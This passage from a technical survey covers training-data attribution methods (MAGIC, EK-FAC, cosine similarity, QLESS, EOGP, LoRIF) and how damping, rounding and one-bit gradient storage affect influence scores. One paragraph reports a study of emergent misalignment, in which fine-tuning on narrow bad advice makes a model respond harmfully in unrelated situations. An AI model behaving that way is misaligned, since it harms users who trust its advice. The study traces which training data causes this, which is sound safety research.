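Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, compared MAGIC with three other methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and tested 50 queries against 400 retrained models:

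| Method | Treatment of training and curvature | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Holds curvature constant within segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses one checkpoint and an approximate inverse | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses one checkpoint, an empirical Fisher matrix and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The ranking follows how closely each method tracks the training run, and Quirke and colleagues generally recommend getting as close to full differentiation as the budget allows. However, the gap between 0.98 and 0.26 doesn't measure the harm done by EK-FAC's curvature errors or by damping. MAGIC predicts what would happen to one particular model, with the same starting weights and data order. An influence function calculated from the final checkpoint has no information about that order, so it could predict the average over many training runs well and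 still score poorly on this test. The ASTRA experiments averaged over random seeds and removed half the data, so their LDS of 0.6 isn't comparable with MAGIC's 0.98 either.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with MAGIC, found similarly high accuracy. With 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.91 for a ResNet-9 and 0.995 for a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters. The paper also tests a way to use fewer backward passes, since one pass can compute the scores for any weighted combination of queries. With 50 passes for 500 queries, its best method had an LDS of only 0.34 for the ResNet-9 and 0.39 for the language model. For now, matching MAGIC's accuracy on many queries takes nearly one backward pass per query.

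### Instability without an inverse

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Standard training often isn't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a smooth version can take work. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. This was much harder than fine-tuning because the full run for their 86-million-parameter model took 30,518 steps.

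The size of Δ_t grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the calculation moved backward. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the largest value in fp32 after about 18,000 to 22,000 steps. By the end, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Negative curvature is one possible cause of the growth. Under plain SGD, a direction with eigenvalue σ multiplies Δ by 1 − ησ at each step, which is greater than 1 when σ is negative. MAGIC avoids the near-cancellation between λ and a negative eigenvalue, but if negative curvature is the cause, that eigenvalue can still make the scores overflow over a long run.

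In another full run, 25.3% of the scores were non-finite. Lee and colleagues repeated it with a limit on the size of Δ (clipping), which left the trained model exactly the same and removed all the non-finite scores. But LDS was only 0.217 and 0.168 with two random seeds, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Each test used 12 retrained models, enough to detect a correlation near 0.98 but possibly too few to detect a modest one. The low LDS is unsurprising because clipping shrinks the contributions from earlier steps relative to later ones, so the scores are no longer the exact derivative.

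MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained for 100 more steps from each, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was 0.86 for one checkpoint and 0.99 for the other three. With the smaller model and 256 sequences per batch, LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, then dropped to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Batch size also mattered, and the experiments don't fully separate its effect from that of training length. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that learning rate and training length are the main influences on one type of error in related methods, but its analysis does not cover MAGIC.

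MAGIC also brings back a form of damping, in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. MAGIC therefore needs a version of Adam that uses √(v + ε_root), which limits the derivative to 1/(2√ε_root), or 500 when ε_root is 10⁻⁶. Like λ, the positive constant ε_root keeps a small number from producing a very large result.

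Lee and colleagues' results with the smaller model show how narrow the useful range can be:

| ε_root | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Non-finite scores, even over a short stretch |
| 10⁻⁶ | LDS of 0.96 over a short stretch |
| 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² | The model solved none of the 200 arithmetic test problems |

With conventional training, the model solved 189 of the 200 problems. It probably failed at larger values of ε_root because ε_root changes training as well as the scores. If a parameter's gradient is steadily 10⁻⁵, v is 10⁻¹⁰, so an ε_root of 10⁻⁶ makes Adam's step about 100 times smaller than usual, and 10⁻⁴ makes it about 1,000 times smaller. No tested value both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run. Quirke and colleagues also call this setting sensitive and use 10⁻⁶.

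Changing ε_root also changed which training data ranked highest. Two short runs used identical blocks of text and differed only in this setting, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.02. Changing the batch size or the optimizer had a similar effect. Each setting produces a different training run, and MAGIC describes only the run it differentiates, so the disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Still, removing the inverse did not make the ranking of individual examples robust to changes in a small constant.

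### Dropping the curvature altogether

The simplest way to avoid inverting the curvature matrix is to leave it out. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used gradient cosine similarity, the inner product of the query and training gradients divided by the product of their lengths. They studied emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. To save compute, they used only the final checkpoint, took gradients only for the small set of weights added during fine-tuning, and compressed the gradients with random projection.

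Paulo and colleagues tested the scores by removing the 20% of examples with the highest or lowest influence and retraining 12 times for each case. For a model trained on bad career advice, about 45% of responses were misaligned. Removing the highest-influence examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the lowest-influence examples raised it to almost 55%. Across three datasets, EK-FAC separated the examples slightly better than cosine similarity, but the two largely agreed. They used cosine similarity for most of their other models because it was much faster.

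Cosine similarity has no λ to tune, but it still reflects a choice about damping. The plain inner product gives the ranking that damped scores approach as λ becomes very large, and cosine similarity also adjusts for the length of each training gradient. In the two-direction example, A scores 0.995 and B scores 0.93. The order is the same as with heavy damping, but the gap is much smaller because B's short gradient no longer lowers its score.

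The plain inner product may be good enough for choosing a fifth of a dataset to remove, where mistakes about individual examples partly average out, but it is riskier for predicting the effects of arbitrary removals. Lee and colleagues tested it on the same retrained models as MAGIC, and its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. It also ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looked plausible for a model learning arithmetic, even though its scores barely predicted the results of retraining.

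## How rounding errors enter influence scores

Influence scores contain numerical error even without the inverse, because a plain inner product still depends on gradients computed with a limited number of digits. Computing a typical score has five stages: running the forward and backward passes that produce each gradient, saving the gradient, building the curvature matrix, inverting it, and adding up the final products. Rounding can cause errors at every stage, and it is eight times coarser in bf16 than in fp16. Underflow and overflow occur when a number is too small or too large for its format, which is mainly a risk in fp16.

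### From a gradient error to a score error

Suppose low precision changes a training gradient t by a small vector δ. The score is linear in the training gradient, so it changes by qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹δ, where q is the query gradient. No direction has a weight above 1/(σ_min + λ), where σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Therefore

**|change in score| ≤ |q| |δ| / (σ_min + λ)**

Rounding changes each entry of t by at most the unit roundoff u times the entry's size, so the rounding error δ satisfies |δ| ≤ u|t| as long as nothing underflows. The score error is therefore at most u|q||t|/(σ_min + λ). Switching from fp16 to bf16 raises this limit eightfold. If σ_min is close to zero, making λ eight times larger brings the limit back to about where it was, but it also changes what the score estimates.

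In the two-direction example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.001 and the query gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has a gradient of length 1 and scores 1 without damping. Rounding to bf16 can move its gradient by up to 0.0039. If all of that error falls in the flat direction, the score moves by 0.1 × 0.0039/0.001, or 0.39. With λ = 0.05 the denominator is 0.051, and the score moves by only 0.008.

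| Format | Largest rounding error in the gradient | Score change at λ = 0 | Score change at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.39 | 0.008 |
| fp16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| fp32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The general limit for bf16 without damping is 3.9, ten times the change in the table, because it allows for a query that lies entirely in the flat direction. Implementations that solve for x = (G + λI)⁻¹q once per query can use a tighter limit, u|x||t|, which only requires the length of x. For A, this limit is 0.39 without damping and 0.0085 with λ = 0.05.

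### Why rounding leaks into flat directions

Rounding can give A a flat component, even though its exact gradient has none, because rounding acts on the gradient's entries, one per parameter, while each eigenvector usually mixes many parameters. Suppose the sharp eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8) in parameter coordinates and the flat one is (0.8, −0.6). A's gradient is then (0.6, 0.8), which bf16 rounds to (0.6016, 0.8008). The first entry grows by 0.26% and the second by 0.10%, so the vector turns slightly and gains a flat component of 0.0008. This raises A's undamped score from 1.00 to 1.08, but raises its damped score by only 0.003 when λ = 0.05.

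In a large network, the rounding errors in billions of gradient entries should behave roughly like independent noise, which spreads evenly over all directions. Nearly all of those directions are flat, so they receive nearly all of the error. If G is the empirical Fisher matrix, the flattest directions also contain very little signal, because the mean square of the training gradients along direction j is σ_j.

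The mean squared length of a training gradient is the sum of the eigenvalues, so rounding noise of relative size u, spread evenly across directions, has a mean square of at most u² times the mean eigenvalue along each one. As a rough estimate, bf16 rounding noise exceeds the typical signal only where the eigenvalue σ_j is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times the mean. Damping of a tenth of the mean eigenvalue is more than 6,000 times larger than this threshold, so it removes almost all the weight those directions would have without damping. Rounding a finished gradient to bf16 should therefore do little harm if the errors are independent of the gradient and of each other.

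Two examples can swap places only if the difference between their errors exceeds the gap between their scores. At λ = 0.05, A leads training example B by 0.56, and bf16 rounding of both gradients can change that gap by at most 0.01. At λ = 0.012, just above the value where their order flips, A leads by only 0.02. Rounding in bf16 could change that gap by up to 0.037, enough to put B first, while rounding in fp16 could change it by only 0.005. In a list of millions of training examples, many neighbors have nearly equal scores, so rounding will usually reorder the middle of the list before it displaces a clear leader.

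### Errors from the forward and backward passes

The limit u|t| covers a single rounding. Computing a gradient involves many roundings, and converting the finished gradient to fp32 does not restore the lost digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small language model's outputs for the same text processed alone and in a batch. The typical change in the gap between the top two output scores was about eight times larger in bf16 than in fp16, and nearly 900 times larger in fp16 than in fp32. Per-example gradients can also change with the batch, and Bergson's *Numerical Stability* page attributes this to optimized attention code.

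Rounding errors don't always cancel. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains that bf16 rounding is unbiased for random data, but that errors can build up in one direction when the data has a particular distribution.

In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) found much larger errors in Gemma-4, a family of open language models. Lee was fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter version on CT scans with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a frozen model. For each prompt, Lee calculated the gradient with respect to these matrices in bf16 and in fp32 from the same weights, then compared the two gradients in six blocks of layers. On image prompts of 2,400 to 3,600 tokens, their median cosine similarity was 0.02 and 0.01 in the two lowest blocks, but 0.98 or more in the top three.

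The effect also occurred without images. Text prompts of about 2,260 tokens had a median of −0.13 in the lowest 12 layers, while short text prompts had a median of about 0.7. The effect depends on the model. On the same CT prompts, Qwen3.8-27B stayed between 0.67 and 0.93.

The bf16 and fp32 gradients disagreed because of the forward pass. An fp32 backward pass that started from the bf16 layer outputs reproduced the bf16 gradient almost exactly, even though those outputs differed from the fp32 ones by only about 1%. To see how much error the gradient could tolerate, Lee multiplied every element of the layer outputs by 1 plus a small random number, using fp32 and five image prompts. Noise of 10⁻⁶ or less left the lower-layer gradient nearly unchanged in all 25 runs. Since fp32 rounding errors are around 10⁻⁷, this supports using fp32 as the reference. With noise of 10⁻⁴, only 3 of 10 runs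 kept a cosine above 0.9 with the original gradient, and the errors in the bf16 values were 30 to 130 times as large as that noise.

Lee argues for repairing the sensitive calculation instead of adding bits. On image prompts, the sensitivity came from the multilayer perceptrons in layers 19 to 21 at the image tokens. On one prompt, a single dark, low-contrast patch near the edge of an image accounted for 54% of the squared length of the gradient arriving at layer 11. More bits make this gradient more precise, but the patch still dominates it. Lee's fix blocks the gradient through those perceptrons at image tokens and leaves the forward pass unchanged. With one random seed, validation loss was 0.364 for ordinary bf16 training, 0.332 for fp32 and 0.298 for bf16 with the fix. The fix also beat ordinary bf16 training with the other three seeds, though all the runs used one model and one task.

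Lee measured gradients, not influence scores, and the fix is poorly suited to attribution. The modified gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.35 with the true fp32 gradient, so a score that used it would no longer estimate an effect on the actual loss. For attribution, fp32 solves the rounding problem, but even the fp32 gradient predicted changes in the loss only over tiny distances. When Lee moved the lower-layer LoRA weights by 10⁻⁴ along it, the loss fell by at most 18% of the predicted amount on two of five prompts and rose on a third. Influence scores rely on this kind of linear prediction, so they could be inaccurate for such prompts at any precision.

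Damping gives little protection against errors this large. If two gradients are at right angles, the difference between them is at least as long as either one, so |δ| is at least |t|, which is 256 times the largest error a single bf16 rounding can cause. In the two-direction example with λ = 0.05, an error as long as A's gradient could change A's score of 0.95 by up to 2.2.

### A broken zero sum in attention

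Errors can also arise in the backward pass. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026, *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*) trained a 450-million-parameter language model with FlashAttention-3, a fast attention implementation that computes in bf16. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens, then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold without any overflow. They froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the attention backward pass of only two layers in fp32. The norm of the model's gradient on eight documents fell by more than a factor of 100, so most of the original gradient was numerical error.

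Part of the error came from an already known rounding step in attention's forward pass. After this step was repaired, the gradients of attention's query vectors (unrelated to the query gradient in an influence score) still had a median error of 219% of their size.

Attention gives each token a set of scores, one for every token it can attend to, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores sum to zero. The backward pass multiplies each derivative by the corresponding token's key vector and adds the products, so anything that all the keys have in common cancels. Rounding the derivatives to bf16 breaks the zero sum. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the derivatives are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. bf16 rounds the first to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. All four keys have 65,536 as their first coordinate, and attention multiplies the result by 1/8, so the first coordinate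 of the gradient is −24 instead of 0. Adding the products in fp32 doesn't help, because the derivatives have already been rounded.

This is directly relevant to attribution because Chen and colleagues measured gradients for individual documents at a fixed checkpoint, as people do when they build gradient stores. Scoring only the multilayer perceptrons, as Grosse and colleagues did, would not avoid the error, since a wrong attention gradient also affects the layers below. The size of the error depends heavily on the model. In the worst-affected layer, it was 253 times as large as the query-vector gradient. In models that Chen and colleagues trained with accurate attention gradients, the same code had an error of about 12% in that layer. Their correction restores the zero sum after rounding. On inputs from the affected layers, it reduced the median error from 219% to 0.34%, about the same as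 the error with fp32 attention.

### Saving gradients and avoiding underflow

Rounding a finished gradient should matter little at ordinary damping, but underflow in fp16 can do much more harm. The smallest positive fp16 number is 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and any magnitude below half of that rounds to zero. A training example that the model already predicts well can have a very short gradient. If the gradient has length 0.001 and is spread evenly over 8 billion parameters, each entry has a magnitude of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Every entry would round to zero in fp16, and the example's score would be exactly zero for every query.

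The limit u|t| no longer holds once entries underflow. Each entry can then be off by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, regardless of its size, and over 8 billion entries these errors can add up to an error vector of length 0.0027. That is 0.27% of a gradient of length 1, which is less than the largest relative rounding error in bf16, but 27% of a gradient of length 0.01. The entries of real gradients vary in size, so the small ones round to zero while the large ones do not, which changes the gradient's direction.

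Underflow was already a familiar problem in training. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) found in *Mixed Precision Training* that about 5% of the weight-gradient values in a speech-recognition model were below 2⁻²⁴. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows a more extreme case, in which every gradient in a network's first layer becomes zero in fp16. Values can also underflow before they are saved because, according to PyTorch's documentation, an operation with fp16 inputs in the forward pass produces fp16 gradients in the backward pass.

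Loss scaling, also called gradient scaling, reduces this problem. The program multiplies the loss by a constant S, which also multiplies every gradient entry by S, and then divides the gradients by S in fp32. If S is a power of two, the scaling itself adds no rounding error unless a number leaves the format's range. In the textbook demonstration, 35.9% of the first-layer gradients were still zero when S was 65,536 (2¹⁶), and S had to reach 2²⁸ before all of them were nonzero.

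S also has an upper limit, because S times the largest entry must stay below 65,504. Narang and colleagues point out that overflow is easy to detect because it produces infinities or undefined values. *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes that a single global factor cannot correct for differences in scale between gradient tensors, which is a reason to give each layer its own factor when saving gradients.

Since scores are linear in the training gradient, using the same S for every example doesn't change the ranking, even if the program never divides S out. Automatic loss scaling is riskier because it adjusts S during a run. If S halves partway through and the program doesn't divide it out, every later example gets half the score it should. Using scaled gradients to build the curvature matrix is worse, because the matrix contains products of two gradients and its eigenvalues grow by S². With S = 1,024,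 a fixed λ would become about a million times smaller relative to the curvature. Setting λ to a fraction of the mean eigenvalue avoids this.

### Building the curvature matrix

A gradient entry can fit within fp16's narrow range when its square does not, as Wu and Chen (2026) note in *Structure-Aware Numerical Stabilization for Half-Precision Proximal Policy Optimization*, a study of reinforcement learning. For example, the square of 300 overflows, and the square of 10⁻⁴ becomes zero. In a curvature matrix, such underflow can cause the loss of positive definiteness that Carson warns about. To avoid overflow when calculating a gradient's length, Wu and Chen divide by the largest entry before squaring. They also use fp32 for sums that affect many values.

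Long sums also lose small terms. If a program adds 1 repeatedly in bf16, the total stops at 256, because 257 needs nine significand bits and rounds back to 256. In fp16 it stops at 2,048. A curvature factor summed this way over a million tokens would be far too small. *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) calls this effect swamping, and Narang and colleagues recommend computing large sums in fp32.

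Even if the sums are accurate, rounding the finished matrix to 16 bits can cause large relative errors in its small eigenvalues. With the eigenvectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the example's matrix has entries of 0.36064, 0.47952 and 0.64036. Rounding them to bf16 lowers the small eigenvalue from 0.001 to about 0.0006, which raises B's undamped score from 10.2 to 16.1. If the program then adds λ = 0.05 in fp32, B's damped score stays within 0.001 of the correct value, 0.39.

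Gradients are less vulnerable to rounding errors than the curvature matrix built from them. *Dion3* (2026) notes that multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares its condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. If the largest singular value of the gradient matrix is 30 times the smallest, the largest eigenvalue of the product is 900 times the smallest. Rounding to bf16 can therefore corrupt the curvature matrix even when the gradients can be rounded safely.

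Solvers such as LiSSA need only products of the Hessian with a vector, but low precision affects those too. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, calculate each product from the difference between gradients at two nearby points. The subtraction cancels the digits that the two gradients share and leaves their rounding errors, and dividing by the small distance between the points then magnifies those errors. Granziol and Juarev estimate typical errors of 10⁻⁵ in fp32 and 10⁻² in bf16. However, when they used bf16 to store the vectors that their eigenvalue algorithm accumulates, the estimated distribution of eigenvalues for a 160-million-parameter model barely changed. The algorithm's inner products stayed in fp32, so this result supports 16-bit storage but doesn't show that 16-bit arithmetic would work throughout.

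### Inversion and the final sum

Low precision can erase the damping. The default λ of 10⁻⁸ from the diffusion experiments becomes zero in fp16. bf16 can represent 10⁻⁸, but it rounds 1 + 0.003 to 1, so even a λ of 0.003 leaves a diagonal entry of 1 undamped when the matrix is inverted. This problem affects EK-FAC less because it adds λ to each eigenvalue separately, so λ is lost only when the eigenvalue is much larger, where damping would have had almost no effect.

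*Convolutional Neural Network Training with Distributed K-FAC* (2020) compared an eigendecomposition with explicit inversion of the two K-FAC factors. As the batch size grew, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell with explicit inversion but stayed above the acceptable level with the eigendecomposition. The explicit method also adds damping to each factor separately, which is not the same as adding λ to the whole matrix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of numerical error.

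*Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) compared number formats more directly, by inverting triangular matrices. Errors in the inverse rose substantially in fp16 for every method. They were higher still in bf16, which rounds more coarsely, for all but one method. That method was unstable and had returned undefined values in fp16, but bf16's wider range allowed it to finish.

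The final inner product adds many positive and negative terms, which often nearly cancel. If the positive terms add up to 1,000.5 and the negative ones to −1,000, the score should be 0.5. bf16 rounds 1,000.5 to 1,000, so the result is zero. fp16 can store 1,000.5 exactly, but it overflows if a partial sum goes much above 65,504. Accumulating in fp32 avoids both problems in this example, even if the gradients are stored in 16 bits. The scores should also stay in fp32, which takes four bytes per example. bf16 has only 128 values from 1 up to 2, so if a million scores fell in that range, thousands of them would typically share each value.

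## Whether gradients can be stored in 16 bits or fewer

With a fixed number of bytes per training example, a gradient store can hold either more coordinates or more bits per coordinate. For example, 100 KB holds 50,000 coordinates at 16 bits each, or 800,000 at one bit each. Supporters of low precision argue that the extra coordinates matter more than the lost precision. Several experiments support this, but one-bit storage has also made some methods' scores nearly useless. The difference seems to depend on what the method does to a gradient before and after rounding it.

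### Choosing fine-tuning data with one-bit gradients

*QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) builds on LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data. LESS computes gradients only for the small LoRA matrices and randomly projects each gradient down to 8,192 coordinates. It scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and gradients from the target task, summed over several checkpoints. LESS doesn't invert a curvature matrix, so it has no λ.

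QLESS rounds the projected gradients before comparing them. For b bits, it divides each coordinate by the largest absolute value in the vector, multiplies by 2^(b−1) − 1 and rounds to the nearest integer. For one bit, it keeps only the sign. With about 270,000 training examples, going from 16 bits to one reduces storage from 16.5 GB to 1.0 GB.

Ananta and colleagues fine-tuned models on the top-scoring 5% of examples and averaged the results of three benchmarks:

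| Model | Random 5% | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.35 | 71.30 | 70.97 | 70.87 | 71.15 | 70.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.71 | 66.22 | 66.20 | 66.31 | 65.81 | 65.93 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.94 | 47.80 | 48.59 | 47.84 | 47.25 | 48.46 |

One-bit selection came within 0.6 points of 16-bit selection on the first two models and did slightly better on Llama 2.

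If each coordinate of a Gaussian random projection is stored only as its sign, that bit records which side of a random plane the gradient lies on. Two gradients at an angle φ land on the same side with probability 1 − φ/π, so the share of matching signs estimates the angle between them. For nearly perpendicular gradients, this estimate is about 1.6 times as noisy as one from the same number of unrounded coordinates. Storing 2.5 times as many one-bit coordinates compensates for the extra noise and still takes less than a sixth of the space of the 16-bit coordinates.

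The benchmark test is coarse, though. On the two newer models, random selection of 5% of the data scored within about 1.5 points of 16-bit selection, and the Llama 3.1 averages varied by about 2 points across trials. With one-bit gradients, benchmark results were also roughly the same whether 0.5% or 5% of the data was selected. Since many different selections score about equally well, the benchmarks could fail to detect a lot of reordering. The results are good evidence for using one-bit gradients to choose a slice of a dataset, but weak evidence that the top 20 documents for a query would stay the same.

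At 2 bits, the choice of scale matters as well as the number of bits. The only possible values are −1, 0 and 1, and when the scale is based on the maximum, any coordinate less than half the largest in magnitude becomes 0. If the 8,192 coordinates were normally distributed, that would set about 95% of them to 0. When Ananta and colleagues based the scale on the mean absolute value instead, the 2-bit average for Llama 2 rose from 47.25 to 48.07. One-bit storage avoids the problem because 0 is not one of its possible values.

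### Query gradients in 8 bits

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested low precision in a method that inverts the curvature. In their diffusion experiments, they multiplied each of 200 query gradients by the inverse curvature, kept the results in memory, and took their inner products with each training gradient as they computed it. At one byte per parameter, the 200 results took up 7.66 GB for the 38.3-million-parameter network.

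One study of diffusion models compared the scores from compressed query gradients with those from uncompressed ones. Rounding to 8 bits left the order of the training examples almost unchanged, so the study used 8-bit query gradients in all its K-FAC experiments. Keeping a low-rank approximation of each query gradient, as Grosse and colleagues had done for language models, worked much worse, probably because a diffusion gradient averages over many noise samples and so isn't close to low rank.

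The query gradient was rounded after the inverse was applied, so the inverse could not magnify the rounding error. If new queries will keep arriving, Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest applying the inverse to each training gradient, then compressing and saving the result. They didn't test this, and a rounded query is an easier case in one respect, because its error is the same vector for every training example, while each rounded training gradient has its own error.

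### How EOGP stores one bit per coordinate

The most ambitious low-precision store is EOGP, the method that Heo and colleagues propose. It relies on half-whitening, which splits the damped inverse evenly between the two gradients:

**I(i) = Σ_j [q_j / √(σ_j + λ)] × [t_j / √(σ_j + λ)]**

The score keeps the same value but becomes a plain inner product between a half-whitened query gradient and a half-whitened training gradient. EOGP stores the half-whitened training gradient in compressed form.

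Heo and colleagues prove that when future queries are unknown, the best linear way to compress half-whitened training gradients to k coordinates is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the k directions that hold the most of their squared length. PCA gives the smallest squared error on the worst query of a given size, averaged over training examples. The proof does not cover the rounding that follows.

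PCA on billions of coordinates is impractical, so EOGP first uses EK-FAC to narrow them down. In each layer, it keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues (262,144 in the OLMo 2 experiments) and divides each coordinate by √(σ_j + λ), where σ_j is the direction's eigenvalue and λ is the usual damping, a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue. PCA, fitted on 10,000 training conversations, then reduces these to between 256 and 8,192 coordinates per layer. PCA also corrects for correlations between directions, which EK-FAC ignores.

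Finally, EOGP keeps the sign of each coordinate and one fp16 scale per layer, equal to the average absolute value of that layer's coordinates. This scale minimizes the squared error for the given signs. The query gradient goes through the same steps but is not rounded. To score an example, the program adds or subtracts the query's coordinates according to the stored signs, multiplies by the scale and sums over layers.

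For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with 2,048 coordinates per layer, this takes 116 KB per example, compared with 62.4 GB for the full 16-bit gradient. The PCA matrices, which all examples share, take another 481 GB. They take more space than the stored gradients until there are about 4.2 million examples.

Heo and colleagues compared EOGP with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF on GPT-2 at equal storage per example. GraSS drops most of a gradient's entries at random and applies a sparse random projection to the rest. EOGP stored each coordinate in one bit, and the others used fp16. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than any of the others did with 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which needs 162 MB.

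Some of this advantage comes from choosing better directions, since EOGP also beat the others at larger budgets when every method used fp16. Heo and colleagues isolated the effect of rounding by comparing one-bit and fp16 versions of EOGP on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The two versions agreed about equally well with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples when they kept the same number of coordinates. The one-bit version did better when both used the same storage, because it could keep about 16 times as many.

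### Fewer numbers instead of fewer bits

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) also supports the case for keeping many rough coordinates, but it saves space without reducing the number of bits per entry. LoGra compresses each layer's gradient into a smaller matrix and stores every entry, whereas LoRIF stores two thin matrices whose product approximates that smaller matrix. For a 200 × 200 matrix, this cuts the number of stored entries from 40,000 to as few as 400.

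The thinnest factors approximate the projected gradients poorly, keeping only 30% to 38% of their squared length for GPT-2. Even so, LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.207 with 16.6 GiB of storage, close to LoGra's 0.214 with 143.7 GiB, because the factorization saved enough space to use a projection with 16 times as many coordinates. Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a larger projection helped more than a more accurate factorization.

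The factorization still lowered LDS. With the same large projection and no factorization, LDS was 0.353, but the store took 2,298 GiB. So a crude copy of the gradients can be the best use of limited space even if it reduces accuracy, and the same could be true of one-bit rounding.

### Where one-bit storage fails

Heo and colleagues also tried one-bit storage with the competing methods on GPT-2. They computed each method's scores in fp16 and in one bit, using the same projection size for both, and measured the correlation between the two across training examples. The table shows the median over 481 queries, with storage measured for the one-bit version:

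| Method | 12 KB | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LoGra, random projection | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| LoGra, PCA projection | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

At 96 KB, one-bit LoGra scores were nearly uncorrelated with the fp16 scores or, with the PCA projection, negatively correlated with them. Retraining confirmed the loss of quality. As storage grew, the LDS of one-bit LoGra and GraSS fell, while that of EOGP and LoRIF rose.

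This is the best evidence against treating low precision as generally safe. One-bit LoGra gave tolerable results with a small store, but enlarging the store made the scores worse. A reader who knew only the QLESS results would not have expected this.

### Rounding before or after the inverse

If a gradient's coordinates are normally distributed, rounding them to one bit introduces an error about 0.6 times as long as the gradient, which is more than 150 times the bf16 rounding-error limit. The effect of this error depends on how much the attribution method magnifies it afterward.

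QLESS has no inverse to magnify the rounding error. LESS divides each training gradient by Adam's running estimate of gradient size, but this happens before projection and rounding, so it doesn't magnify the error either. EOGP rounds after half-whitening, so only the query's half of the inverse acts on the error. LoGra stores plain projected gradients and applies the inverse to the query at query time, so the error is multiplied by the full 1/(σ_j + λ).

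The two-direction example shows the effect. With λ = 0.05, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.39. Suppose the store keeps one sign per direction and one scale for each training gradient. A's gradient has no flat component, but a one-bit store has no zero and must pick a sign for it, which gives A two possible scores:

| When the rounding happens | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inverse | 1.46 or −0.50 | 0.44 |
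| After half-whitening | 0.69 or 0.26 | 0.45 |
| After the full inverse | 0.52 or 0.43 | 1.18 |

Rounding before the inverse makes A's score depend almost entirely on chance. Rounding after the full inverse protects A's score but triples B's, because the inverse makes B's flat coordinate about ten times its sharp one and a single scale can't represent both. Half-whitening has the smallest worst error of the three, though with only two coordinates it can still rank B above A.

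Half-whitening helps partly by making the coordinates more similar in scale. If the EK-FAC eigenvalues σ_j match the mean squares of the training gradients, each half-whitened coordinate has mean square σ_j/(σ_j + λ), which is between 0.5 and 1 whenever σ_j exceeds λ. Heo and colleagues suggest the same explanation for EOGP's robustness but haven't tested it.

The order of operations can't yet explain the GraSS results, because Heo and colleagues don't say whether their version rounded gradients before or after applying the inverse. The example suggests that rounding to a single bit could give poor results in either order.

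### Why LoRIF is an exception

LoRIF's results contradict the simple rule that rounding must come after the inverse. Like LoGra, LoRIF stores plain factors and applies the inverse when a query arrives, yet its correlation stayed at 0.82 for every store size.

This is probably because LoRIF uses a much simpler inverse. It estimates the curvature only in the r sharpest directions of each layer, and Heo and colleagues set r to 256. Those directions get the usual weight of 1/(σ_j + λ), and all others get 1/λ. The score is therefore a plain inner product with reduced weight in 256 directions per layer. In a plain inner product, errors in thousands of coordinates largely average out, as they do in QLESS.

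LoGra's inverse reduces the weight of many more directions, including those of moderate curvature, which account for much of the agreement between gradients. The flattest directions keep nearly the full 1/λ weight. Errors from one-bit storage spread into all directions, so the flattest ones contain a lot of error and little signal. The damage should get worse as the projection grows, because a larger projection reintroduces small eigenvalues. LoGra's correlations did fall as the projection grew, while LoRIF's stayed level with its cutoff fixed at 256.

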